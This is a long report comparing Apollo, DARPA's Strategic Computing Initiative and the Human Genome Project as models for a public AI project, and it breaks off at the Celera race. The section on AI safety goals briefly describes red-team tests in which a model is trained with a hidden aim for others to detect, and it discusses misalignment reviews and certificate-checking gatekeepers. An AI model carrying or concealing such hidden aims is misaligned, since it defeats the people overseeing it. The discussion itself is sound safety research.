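# Apollo, DARPA and the Human Genome Project as models for a public AI project

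## The Apollo program and the calls to repeat it for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the systems that come closest to it, largely to their own plans. Since 2023 some researchers, executives and officials have asked governments to play a larger role, and many cite a precedent: the Apollo program, which put Americans on the Moon; DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research; or the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. They want a public AI project, in which government sets the goal and pays for or directs the work, whoever carries it out. At its largest, this would be a megaproject, a single program that costs billions of dollars over several years.

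"An Apollo program for AI" has meant two different things. One is a national programme to build AGI and spread it through the economy. Leader (2023), in *Charting a New Course*, proposed a National AGI Development Agency that would take its public engagement from Apollo and its intensity from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. A more military version of the idea followed in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

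Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, thought the Commission had picked the wrong project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that a secret, military and centralised programme would feed public suspicion, much as the link with weapons had hurt nuclear power. It would also draw the United States into competing with China at building, which China does very well. They preferred Apollo, which they described as public, civilian and open. Their version would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for civilian applications, unfashionable lines of research, safety and security work, a national store of data and new power plants, and it would include diplomacy with China.

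An Apollo program for AI can also mean a programme for technical safety alone. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, set out ten steps for containing new technologies in *The Coming Wave* (2023). The first is "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety", as quoted in a review in Issues in Science and Technology.

### A goal anyone could see, and a government that bought the parts

Apollo began as a response to the Soviet Union. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened in 1958. At the end of 1960 it had no approved plan for sending people into space after Project Mercury, its first series of crewed flights. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, recounts that President Eisenhower's science advisers thought a Moon landing feasible for $26 billion to $38 billion, but Eisenhower would fund little more than early work on a spacecraft. A panel advising the next president, John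 F. Kennedy, criticised NASA for favouring crewed flight over robotic probes that yielded more science. In April 1961, the Soviet Union put the first human into space. That month Kennedy asked for a programme with "dramatic results in which we could win", quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. On 25 May he told Congress that the country should land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade.

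The United States had by then flown one astronaut, for fifteen minutes. In a discussion among Apollo's managers, published as NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), Robert Gilruth, who ran Mercury, remembered telling Kennedy that a landing might be possible but that he wasn't sure. Max Faget, who designed much of the Mercury spacecraft, recalled in the same discussion that the engineers knew what they had to do, though nobody had worked out how to do it in ten years. They already planned to fly past the Moon, then orbit it, then land. The two-man Gemini flights let them practise joining spacecraft in orbit. The doubts were therefore mostly about engineering and time, and Apollo had a good deal of what Levin and Maas, writing about AI, call runway, meaning that people understood the problem well enough for large funding to finish it quickly.

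The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written in 2009 for legislators who wanted an Apollo program for energy, identifies three conditions besides money: the public felt a threat, politicians turned that threat into one concrete goal, and the government itself was the customer for the results. Apollo had five official aims, including "preeminence in space," but only the landing had an endpoint that anyone could check on television.

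Most of the people who built Apollo did not work for NASA. Levine writes that, with a few exceptions, the agency's scientists and engineers made no flight hardware. They planned the missions, set the limits within which companies designed the machines, and judged the results. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, the main contracts for the Saturn V rocket went to Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and IBM, with more than 250 subcontractors under them. NASA's purchasing actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. By 1967 some 20,000 firms and more than 400,000 people were working on the agency's programmes.

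NASA nonetheless kept its own laboratories, for a reason that applies fairly well to AI. Levine argues that without research experience, government staff could never have stayed independent of the contractors, because they could not have told good work from bad. Chessen and Martell want government and companies to work together to test AI rigorously for threats to national security. An agency that cannot itself train a large model or examine how one works would have to take the developer's word for what the model does.

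Apollo is a less useful model for the seller's position. Only NASA wanted to buy a Moon rocket, while AI developers sell to the whole economy and were building toward AGI before any government asked them to. An agency that tried to direct them through contracts would therefore have less leverage than NASA did.

### What Apollo cost

Published totals for Apollo's cost differ by billions of dollars because they count different things. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) used NASA's yearly budget submissions to calculate direct spending of $20.6 billion on spacecraft, rockets, development and operations between fiscal years 1960 and 1973. Ground facilities, salaries and overhead added $5.2 billion. The sum, $25.8 billion, is within two percent of what NASA told Congress in 1973 and equals about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's lower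 figure, $19.4 billion, comes from an older table that understates the direct costs and omits the indirect ones. In *Project Apollo 1960–1973*, Dreier estimates that a programme taking the same share of the economy in 2020 would have needed about $655 billion.

The literature gives two figures for peak-year spending as a share of gross domestic product, 0.4 percent and 0.8 percent. The Congressional Research Service arrives at 0.4 percent by counting only the $3.0 billion that went to Apollo in 1966. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 0.8 percent, the share for all of NASA, to estimate how much computing power such a sum would buy today. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total that year at $4.5 billion, only about 0.6 percent, because its older table covers the research and development account and leaves out construction and administration,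 according to Dreier. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore a low count of Apollo spending.

Chessen and Martell write that Apollo consumed about 0.4 percent of US GDP "annually", or $100 billion a year in today's economy. That was the peak, and spending was well below it in most of the programme's fourteen years.

Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. It fell partly because the largest bills come during design and testing, and partly because of politics. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, says in a foreword to Levine's book that the agency never had a "blank check", contrary to legend. Influential people nearly succeeded in cutting Apollo's budget below what it needed, and even NASA's friends warned that any sign of another large programme would lose NASA the votes to finish this one. Webb put off decisions about what would follow Apollo. In its 1973 budget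 proposal, NASA reported that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

Apollo's funding model suits a short, intensive project. But much of what Chessen and Martell want in the broader of the two AI proposals, such as advisers for small businesses, public education and a maintained store of national data, needs funding for decades and has no end date.

### The fire

North American Aviation built both the second stage of the Saturn V and the command module, the astronauts' cabin. By late 1965 both were behind schedule and over budget. Major General Samuel Phillips, the Air Force officer who directed Apollo from NASA headquarters, took a team to the company to find out why. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company's president, Leland Atwood, "I could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance." North American had rescheduled one important test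 article five times. Its cost estimate for a set of ten rocket stages had more than tripled, and the first crewed spacecraft was more than a year behind. NASA's inspectors also kept finding defects that the company's own inspectors had missed.

Thirteen months later, on 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into a command module on the launch pad to rehearse a flight planned for mid-February. The sealed cabin held pure oxygen at more than normal atmospheric pressure. A fire started, most probably from an electrical arc near the floor, and burst the cabin about fifteen seconds after the crew first reported it. The hatch opened inward and took at least ninety seconds to remove even in normal conditions, and the pressure inside now held it shut. The three men died of asphyxiation. It took nearly five minutes to get the hatch off. The first firemen arrived after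 nearly nine minutes and the first doctor after about twelve.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) focuses less on the wiring than on the failure to class the test as hazardous. NASA had commissioned research on fires in pure oxygen. But Mercury and Gemini had both flown with it, hundreds of hours of testing had passed without trouble, and officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, an attitude the committee called complacency. That belief influenced the cabin's design. It had no fire extinguisher, and the designers rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might spring open in space.

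How much of this to blame on the deadline is harder to settle. NASA testified that the problems Phillips had found did not lead to the fire. But Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, in additional views printed with the committee's findings, noted that investigators never identified the ignition source and that this spacecraft had been on the production line when Phillips visited. The most telling evidence is Webb's testimony in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule drew partly on knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". But the schedule does not explain why hundreds of trained people missed the danger, since classifying the test as hazardous would have taken far less time than rebuilding the cabin.

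On the day of the fire, Webb appointed an eight-member board to investigate it, with six members from NASA. The board was open about the engineering problems, calling the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and criticising NASA's management as well as the contractor's work. *Chariots for Apollo*, the 1979 history by Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, says many reporters had expected such a board to bury the story. The Senate committee took the severity of the findings as a sign of objectivity.

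The management problems came to light by another route. In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale, acting on a reporter's tip, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, asked NASA about a report by Phillips. One reply was, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In April Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips "has not given us a copy of any report," although Phillips had enclosed ten copies with his letter of December 1965. By May the report was public knowledge, and officials of both NASA and the company were describing it as a major review. Webb had apparently not known about it. Congress got its first copy from an unofficial source.

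Brooke and Percy worried that without a disaster these failings might never have come to light. They proposed fixed conditions for notifying Congress, such as a projected overrun of 15 percent on a major contract, or any contractor review as exceptional as Phillips's. They also suspected that North American had felt safe because NASA seemed to have no alternative supplier once it had signed the contract. But Time reported from the hearings that in late 1965 NASA had considered taking away some of the company's work. A public AI project that gave long contracts to a few leading developers, as the Commission suggested, would face the same lack of alternative suppliers from the start.

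NASA then stripped most of the flammable material out of the cabin, fitted a quick-opening hatch, made it possible to fill the cabin with air on the pad, and set up a flight safety office separate from the office that ran the flights. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, the first crewed flight slipped by 17 or 18 months and the estimated cost of the programme rose by $472 million, about two percent. NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

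Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in August 1967. NASA calls the panel independent, but the original law gave it a modest role. It was to review plans "that are referred to it", in the wording NASA reproduces, and advise the agency's Administrator. The Administrator appoints up to nine members, of whom as many as four may be NASA staff, under the statute printed in PolicyRisk's *§31101 Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*. In 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident investigators called the panel ineffective and its members resigned. Their nine replacements had never worked for NASA and could set their own agenda, Flight International reported. Congress later required the panel to report yearly to Congress as well as to the agency, as NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* explains. This later version, which came thirty-six years after the original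 and after the loss of two more crews, is the better one to copy for AI.

### Was Apollo open, civilian, trusted and peaceful?

Chessen and Martell's picture of Apollo is partly accurate. NASA conducted its flights openly and could say to the press and to scientists from eighty cooperating nations, in Webb's words, "Come and bring your camera." It was less open about its management. Mondale complained that the agency swamped Congress with engineering detail but gave it too little information about policy and management. An AI agency could easily repeat this by publishing hundreds of demonstrations and technical papers while withholding the one internal review needed to judge safety.

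Civilian control of NASA was also real, although the agency depended on military support. Eisenhower wanted space kept peaceful and did not want another huge programme in the Pentagon. But the law that created NASA also required it to share discoveries of military value, and Levine shows that the young agency relied heavily on the Defense Department for launch vehicles, launch sites, officers and the administration of contracts. Chessen and Martell would probably not object to these military ties, since they praise Apollo's dual-use technology and want AI for defence as well.

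Chessen and Martell's claim about trust is weaker. They argue that openness leads to trust and trust to success, but Apollo is poor evidence for that order of events. Webb remembered strong public and private opposition to crewed flight throughout the 1960s, and after the fire senators from both parties warned that NASA's evasions had damaged public confidence in the agency. The pride that Webb also remembered came from successful missions.

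Their weakest claim is that an Apollo framing would make a race less likely. Apollo was itself a race. Kennedy chose the Moon because the United States might get there first, and Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the country paid for the programme "like a race it had to win". Kennedy proposed at the United Nations in September 1963 that the United States and the Soviet Union go together, but nothing came of the offer. In the comparison's favour, the loser of the Moon race lost little besides prestige, but the Commission wants AGI because it expects much more than prestige from it.

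Chessen and Martell respond by denying that AGI is a "wonder weapon." They expect it to behave like a general-purpose technology, whose benefits go to the country that applies it most widely. That would make finishing first less important and give countries less reason to race, whatever the project is called. But if they are wrong, calling the project civilian will do little to reassure Beijing.

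But the same answer makes their programme much less like Apollo. A technology that pays off through wide adoption has private customers and many goals, and the Congressional Research Service describes an earlier case in which the United States spent Apollo-like sums on such a problem. After the 1973 oil embargo, the government funded energy research meant to diversify supply, protect the environment and produce things that would sell, aims that often conflicted. It spent about $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, and the early, best-funded part is generally judged less successful than the Moon landing. Chessen and Martell's objectives look more like those of the energy programme than those of Apollo.

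### What would count as the landing for AI safety?

Suleyman's version is narrower, which should help, but its goal lacks Apollo's greatest strength. Even a hostile observer could tell whether Kennedy's goal had been met, and nothing that happened later could undo it. Neither is true of "AI is safe", which claims that certain things will not happen, across uses that nobody has listed, in models that developers keep replacing. A long record without accidents does not prove such a claim. Before the Apollo 1 fire, the engineers who filled the command module with oxygen had run many tests in which nothing burned, and they took that record as proof of safety.

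One could pick an easily measured target, such as money spent or researchers employed. Suleyman also wants the law to require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. An auditor could check that quickly, but it measures effort, which might go into methods that don't work.

Defined tests would come closer. One team might train a hidden aim into a model, and a second team that knew nothing about the aim would have to find it. A programme could set a series of such tests, each harder than the last, as the Gemini flights practised parts of the Moon mission. The results would be visible and hard to dispute, but partial, because a method that finds a planted aim may miss one that arose by itself in training, and researchers would have to show again that the method works on the next generation of models. Suleyman seems aware of this. The second of his ten steps is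 auditing, because he thinks safety measures "will struggle to be effective" if nobody can verify them.

Apollo's money and urgency came from having a single finish. This matters even if, as a defender could reply, "Apollo" here means only a lot of money and urgency, and no single finish is needed. Even after the fire, the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences supported the target date as an essential management tool, without which the work would take more and more time and money. A safety programme with no date lacks that tool, but setting a date encourages the kind of compromise Webb described, in which people know how to make the thing safer but put it off because of the schedule.

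The flight safety office and the advisory panel are the parts of Apollo that most resemble what Suleyman is asking for, and neither had a landing as its goal. The panel, which grew out of Apollo, continued after the program ended. NASA scheduled one of its meetings for 31 August 2026, more than fifty-three years after the last astronauts left the Moon.

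## DARPA and its attempt to build machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

President Eisenhower created DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Alarm over Soviet rockets also led to the creation of NASA. As Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA oversaw American space projects until NASA opened. It also screened proposals from the armed services, which had become very keen on new technology. The Army, for example, wanted a base on the Moon. During the 1960s DARPA's staff tired of rejecting proposals and began to promote technologies themselves.

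DARPA runs no laboratories. Its programme managers, most of whom stay only a few years, choose teams in universities and companies, pay them, and stop paying if the work disappoints. They can drop nearly any project, whereas NASA, with its one clear goal, could not drop the Moon rocket just because it was late. In 1981 DARPA had 147 staff, about half of them programme managers, and a budget of $576 million. Once an idea works in principle, the agency tries to pass it to a military service or a company that will turn it into a product.

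Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, think the DARPA model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". This means that the research serves a practical mission, the technology is young, and good ideas are getting stuck because nobody else carries them forward. The S-curve describes how many technologies improve slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Programme managers also need real authority to design programmes and to pick and manage projects.

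In 1983 DARPA tried something closer to a megaproject, the Strategic Computing Initiative. It aimed to produce machine intelligence within about ten years and cost just over $1 billion.

### A plan to advance everything at once

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. In the autumn of 1981 he told the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, that computing needed a large infusion of money. Japan was then unveiling its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers for AI. Cooper came to doubt that the Japanese project was much of a threat, but it was a strong argument to take to Congress.

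Kahn drew his plan as a pyramid. Better chips would make possible faster computers with many processors working in parallel. These computers would run AI software, which would control intelligent machines. Much of the software would consist of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human experts. Kahn wanted the software to be generic, so that one reasoning program or one vision program would serve many purposes.

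Cooper had run a NASA centre and wanted military products delivered by set dates. Kahn and his colleagues thought he was importing the methods of Apollo, whose engineers had known their goal from the start. Kahn compared his research to the Lewis and Clark expedition across the American West, and said nobody could have asked the two men to describe in advance what they would find. In September 1983, Kahn went into hospital. Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited from Xerox, rewrite the plan around the armed forces. Kahn agreed to supply the milestones on condition that the document named no author.

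The final plan had one application for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could scout 50 kilometres across country on its own, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Air Force pilots would get an "associate" to help with everything from navigation to tactics, and the Navy would get a system for managing battles. The vehicle alone would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules a second.

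Roland and Shiman fault the sequence because the companies building the vehicle and the associate had to start before the technology they were supposed to use existed. The companies could either wait for breakthroughs to arrive on schedule or use existing technology.

### What happened to the vehicle, and to the rest

Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the vehicle, mostly used existing technology. Its engineers had to pass public demonstrations, so they wrote software for those demonstrations. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of the history, quotes passages from it that show how fragile the result was. Shadows, patches in the asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road all confused the vision system. When the engineers mounted the camera so that it could turn with the road, the vehicle veered back and forth until it ran off.

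In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes had the vehicle drive off-road along a route it had chosen from a digital map, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour in its yearly demonstration, four more than DARPA required. The next day Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told a panel of officials and researchers reviewing the project that it was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques instead of using the new research. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle either, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

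The programme's funding and managers also kept changing. At the end of 1985 Congress took $47.5 million from DARPA's budget, as Salisbury recounts in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). A deficit law then imposed automatic cuts, from which President Reagan exempted his missile-defence programme. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left in 1985. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, doubted that generic AI was feasible and turned the work towards narrower military systems. His successor, Jack Schwartz, stopped funding expert systems that weren't progressing. Stephen Squires, who had managed the computer-architecture work from early on, cared increasingly about speed for its own sake. DARPA had seven directors in the programme's ten years, one of them acting, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Hardly anyone noticed when the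 programme ended in June 1993, by which time DARPA had moved its computer research to other goals.

Some of the programme's work succeeded. The Navy put its planning systems into regular use. By late 1989 a speech program could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. The programme also supported a service Kahn had started earlier, which made working chips from designs sent in by students and researchers. The parallel computers did better than planned. The aim had been a billion operations a second by 1992, and in March 1991 Thinking Machines, which DARPA had backed heavily, claimed a record of 5.2 billion. Another program, DART, planned military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within months, but he was not a neutral judge.

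The pilot's associate yielded only some useful parts before it was cancelled, and the programme never produced generic expert systems or generic vision. Roland and Shiman conclude that it failed "for want of connection", because nobody managed to join the pieces into a system. *ARPA and SCI* attributes the failure much less to the managers, and argues that the technology was not ready and no reorganisation could have changed that.

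The hardware record favours that second explanation. Kahn and his colleagues had thought that a lack of computing power was holding expert systems back. Computers became more powerful, but expert systems still did not scale, because writing down what a person knows, rule by rule, never became practical for broad subjects. Still, the managers' choices mattered somewhat. Carnegie Mellon's later vehicle, Navlab-II, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Strategic Computing had discounted that method. The computers of the 1980s were far too slow for neural networks to do what they do now, but a manager who had funded more of that work would have been backing a method that eventually succeeded.

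In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic argued that it was misleading to call the whole programme a failure, because there are few ways to score a programme with so many shifting aims and spin-offs can take decades. That is a fair way to judge a collection of research grants, but it is generous to a programme that Cooper sold to Congress with a timetable.

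### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask when a government could usefully spend on AGI at the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project. They observe that money cannot speed up progress on every problem. In 1932 the United States could have put 40 percent of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, since nobody knew what to buy. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that many teams could work on at once. Levin and Maas say the problem had gained "surface area". A field with enough of it is "on the runway", or ready for a sprint, as spaceflight largely was in 1961.

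"Roadmap to a Roadmap" warns that governments could suddenly switch from cooperating on AGI to racing for it. As long as no amount of money would produce AGI soon, a government gives up little by cooperating with its rivals. Once it believes that a well-funded sprint would work, it has to assume that its rivals have noticed too, and each has a reason to start first. Safety would suffer in the rush. The paper therefore proposes that researchers agree in advance on how to recognise the point at which a sprint could succeed.

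They describe three possibilities. AGI may need more basic research before any runway appears. The field may already be on the runway, if adding computing power and data to existing kinds of systems is enough. Or there may never be a runway, because one cheap discovery will suddenly make existing technology general. In 2020 they thought it most likely that the field was still approaching the runway, partly because almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They conceded that everyone might be overlooking the truth.

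Their signals for the future are more useful than that verdict. A field nearing the runway should have:

- defined sub-problems that would add up to AGI if solved;
- a known relation between what goes in (computing power, data, time) and what comes out;
- progress that depends more on capital than on rare insights;
- several ways around each obstacle;
- quick feedback on whether an approach works;
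- laboratories and governments that suddenly seek or spend much more.

Levin and Maas say in a footnote that DARPA "effectively misjudged that it was on the runway" in Strategic Computing. This is true of the plan that Cooper took to Congress, which included scheduled breakthroughs. It is less true of Kahn, who thought several fields were ripe but resisted naming end products and dates. An earlier draft of the plan even said that success depended on "technological breakthroughs", which is close to admitting that there was no runway. Strategic Computing also doesn't test a true sprint, because it cost about $100 million a year, while Levin and Maas have something like $80 billion a year in mind.

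It does expose a difficulty with their first signal. Kahn's pyramid had plenty of defined sub-problems, and their solutions looked as though they would fit together. But one sub-problem, the generic expert system, depended on a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve, and from the outside it looked much like the others.

### The same test in late 2026

Most of the capability signals now point to a runway. Developers can improve their models by adding computing power, and they get quick feedback on software because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. The behaviour signals have changed too, as technology companies now spend well over $80 billion a year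 on AI, a sum that Levin and Maas had expected only governments to reach. Their second possibility, that existing methods plus resources would be enough, looks much more likely now than it did to them.

That doesn't show how much time is left. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

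The same review is much less encouraging about alignment. METR did not attribute the low risk mainly to alignment training or safeguards, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that a higher risk would have shown up. The feedback is therefore poor by the standard of the test, because a team that cannot tell whether a model is misaligned has no way to know whether last year's money made the next model better aligned.

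The relation between effort and result is just as unclear. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Amarel had seen a similar problem forty years earlier, when a vision system built for one setting would not work in another. Many teams could work on some parts of alignment at the same time, such as building tests or monitoring tools. But nobody can yet list sub-problems whose solutions would together produce an aligned AGI.

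So a crash programme might well bring AGI closer, while a crash programme for alignment would probably spend much of its money on work that turns out not to matter. This is a problem for a single public project meant to do both, because extra money would speed up capability first. Alignment fits the conditions that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues set for DARPA's model much better, because it has a mission, its methods are young, and a manager can back several of them and drop the ones that fail.

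A reply to this is that capable AI could do much of the safety work itself. One DARPA-style programme is based on that possibility.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British funding agency modelled on DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the aim of using AI in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. For an AI system that will control a power grid, for example, people and AI first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, which might limit the probability of a harmful outcome. An AI system then searches for a controller and for a certificate, which shows mathematically that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, which is far easier than finding it. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through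 such a "gatekeeper".

The guarantee covers the model of the grid, which may be wrong, and the specification, which may omit something. Ammann, who directs the programme, accepts that people mostly have to trust these two, and part of the work is building tools to help audit them. A bigger doubt is whether anyone can write a specification for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about anything, which is harder than writing one for a power grid.

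ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three technical areas and opened with a funding call worth £3.5 million for the first. In June 2025 it offered £18 million for one team to lead the machine-learning work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by the end of that year the agency had moved away from its plans for that area and put more effort into the tools, and a change of leadership and a shift towards applications followed.

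Ammann gives two reasons. General AI models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected, so the £18 million went to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, some of the money for applications was unspent, and the programme was due to end in late 2027. That August, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still had an open call for applications, but the agency warned that it expected to fund only a few projects and might make no awards in some rounds.

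The DARPA model worked well when ARIA's managers saw that the field had changed and redirected the £18 million within months. Martin Marietta, by contrast, spent about three years tuning a vehicle to pass demonstrations. But no technical result forced the decision to drop the gatekeeper consensus. ARIA can pay people to build a gatekeeper, but it has no power to make OpenAI or Anthropic use one.

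DARPA also could not require anyone to use what it funded. The Navy adopted its planning systems because it wanted them, and the Army was free to ignore its autonomous vehicle. An unused invention usually wastes only the money spent developing it, but a single AI developer that declines a good safety method can put everyone else at risk from its model. Secure software is therefore a sensible thing for ARIA to build, because a hospital or a power company can adopt it without any AI developer's consent. It offers some protection after a dangerous model is released, but stopping the release would take a law, a regulator or a contract with conditions, because a research funder's grants bind only the people who accept them.

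## The Human Genome Project and its race with Celera, 1990 to 2003

The Human Genome Project also ran on grants, which gave its funders enough control for most of the 1990s because few laboratories could sequence human DNA on a large scale without their money. In 1998 a company named Celera set out to sequence the genome with private money, and the funders had to compete with an organization they could not direct.

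A genome is all of an organism's DNA. It carries hereditary information in a string of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3.1 billion of these units, and sequencing it means working out their order. Genes are the stretches that cells use to make proteins. Finding a single gene could take ten years without the whole sequence, but a researcher who has the sequence can look the gene up.

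The US Department of Energy was the first funder. It had long studied how radiation affects heredity, and its national laboratories were running short of nuclear work. In 1986 it put $5.3 million into a genome programme, which one academic biologist called "a scheme for unemployed bomb makers" (Lambright, 2002, *Managing "Big Science"*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, soon joined and took the lead under James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, became the third large funder.

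The Human Genome Project cost $3.3 billion from 1988 to 2002, according to Lambright's figures. NIH paid $2.07 billion, the Department of Energy $0.95 billion and the Wellcome Trust $0.31 billion. The total was about an eighth of what Apollo cost, without adjusting for inflation. Only a small fraction of the money went to sequencing human DNA. The rest went to maps, machines, software, ethics research and the genomes of simpler organisms.

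Sequencing is unusually easy to divide among laboratories. Each can sequence its part of a chromosome without waiting for the others, and neighbouring pieces overlap, so anyone can check that they fit. In Levin and Maas's terms, the problem had plenty of surface area but was not yet on the runway in 1988. That year the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, endorsed the project but opposed an immediate crash programme. It first wanted maps of known markers along each chromosome, which show where a piece belongs. The biologist David Baltimore had guessed that sequencing would take 100 years, which would have been about right with 1985 technology, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. The genome planners paid for better technology first and left intensive sequencing until later, unlike DARPA, which had scheduled its breakthroughs.

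While NASA had bought its hardware from companies, Watson funded research centres, at first six, all at universities. By 2001 there were 16 major sequencing centres in the United States and abroad. NIH staff also helped solve technical problems that no single laboratory could manage, according to Northwestern University's *Digital archive reveals how NIH built the field of genomics* (2026).

### The Bermuda Principles

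The project's many laboratories needed rules on who could see whose data, and when. From 1992 the American funders let laboratories hold data for up to six months before releasing it. John Sulston in England and Robert Waterston in St. Louis wanted a much stricter rule. They had worked together on the genome of a roundworm, in a small field where researchers shared results long before publication to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work.

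In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust gathered about 50 scientists and officials at a hotel in Bermuda. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from its transcript and the participants' notes. Sulston and Waterston proposed immediate release of sequence data. One delegate said many people there disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see their mistakes. In the last session Sulston wrote a draft on a whiteboard and the delegates voted by show of hands. Official accounts call the vote unanimous. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at NIH, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the meeting, doubts there was even a majority.

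The Bermuda Principles called for large centres to post every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably daily, and to send finished sequence to public databases at once. Prompt release would keep the centres from getting a head start on using the data. It would also make raw sequence much harder to patent, because nobody could present a published sequence as new.

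Collins was not sure that he had the authority to agree to any of this. The Principles had force because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made them a condition of its grants in 1996. NIH did the same that April in softer words, asking for release "as rapidly as possible". The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities patent inventions made with federal money, so NIH could not forbid patents. It discouraged them and said it would watch for them. At later meetings, the centres had to compare what they had released with what they had promised, and they could reserve new regions only in proportion to their past output.

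Germany's research ministry, by contrast, let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not participating in the Human Genome Project. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. The largest Japanese group also came to follow the Principles, without a formal change of policy. Compliance was never complete, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every three months.

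### The race

Craig Venter had quarrelled with the project's leaders since 1991, when his employer, NIH, tried to patent gene fragments he had found. Watson called that "sheer lunacy". Venter left for a non-profit institute. In 1995 the institute published the first complete genome of a living organism, a bacterium, which he had sequenced using a method that NIH had refused to fund.

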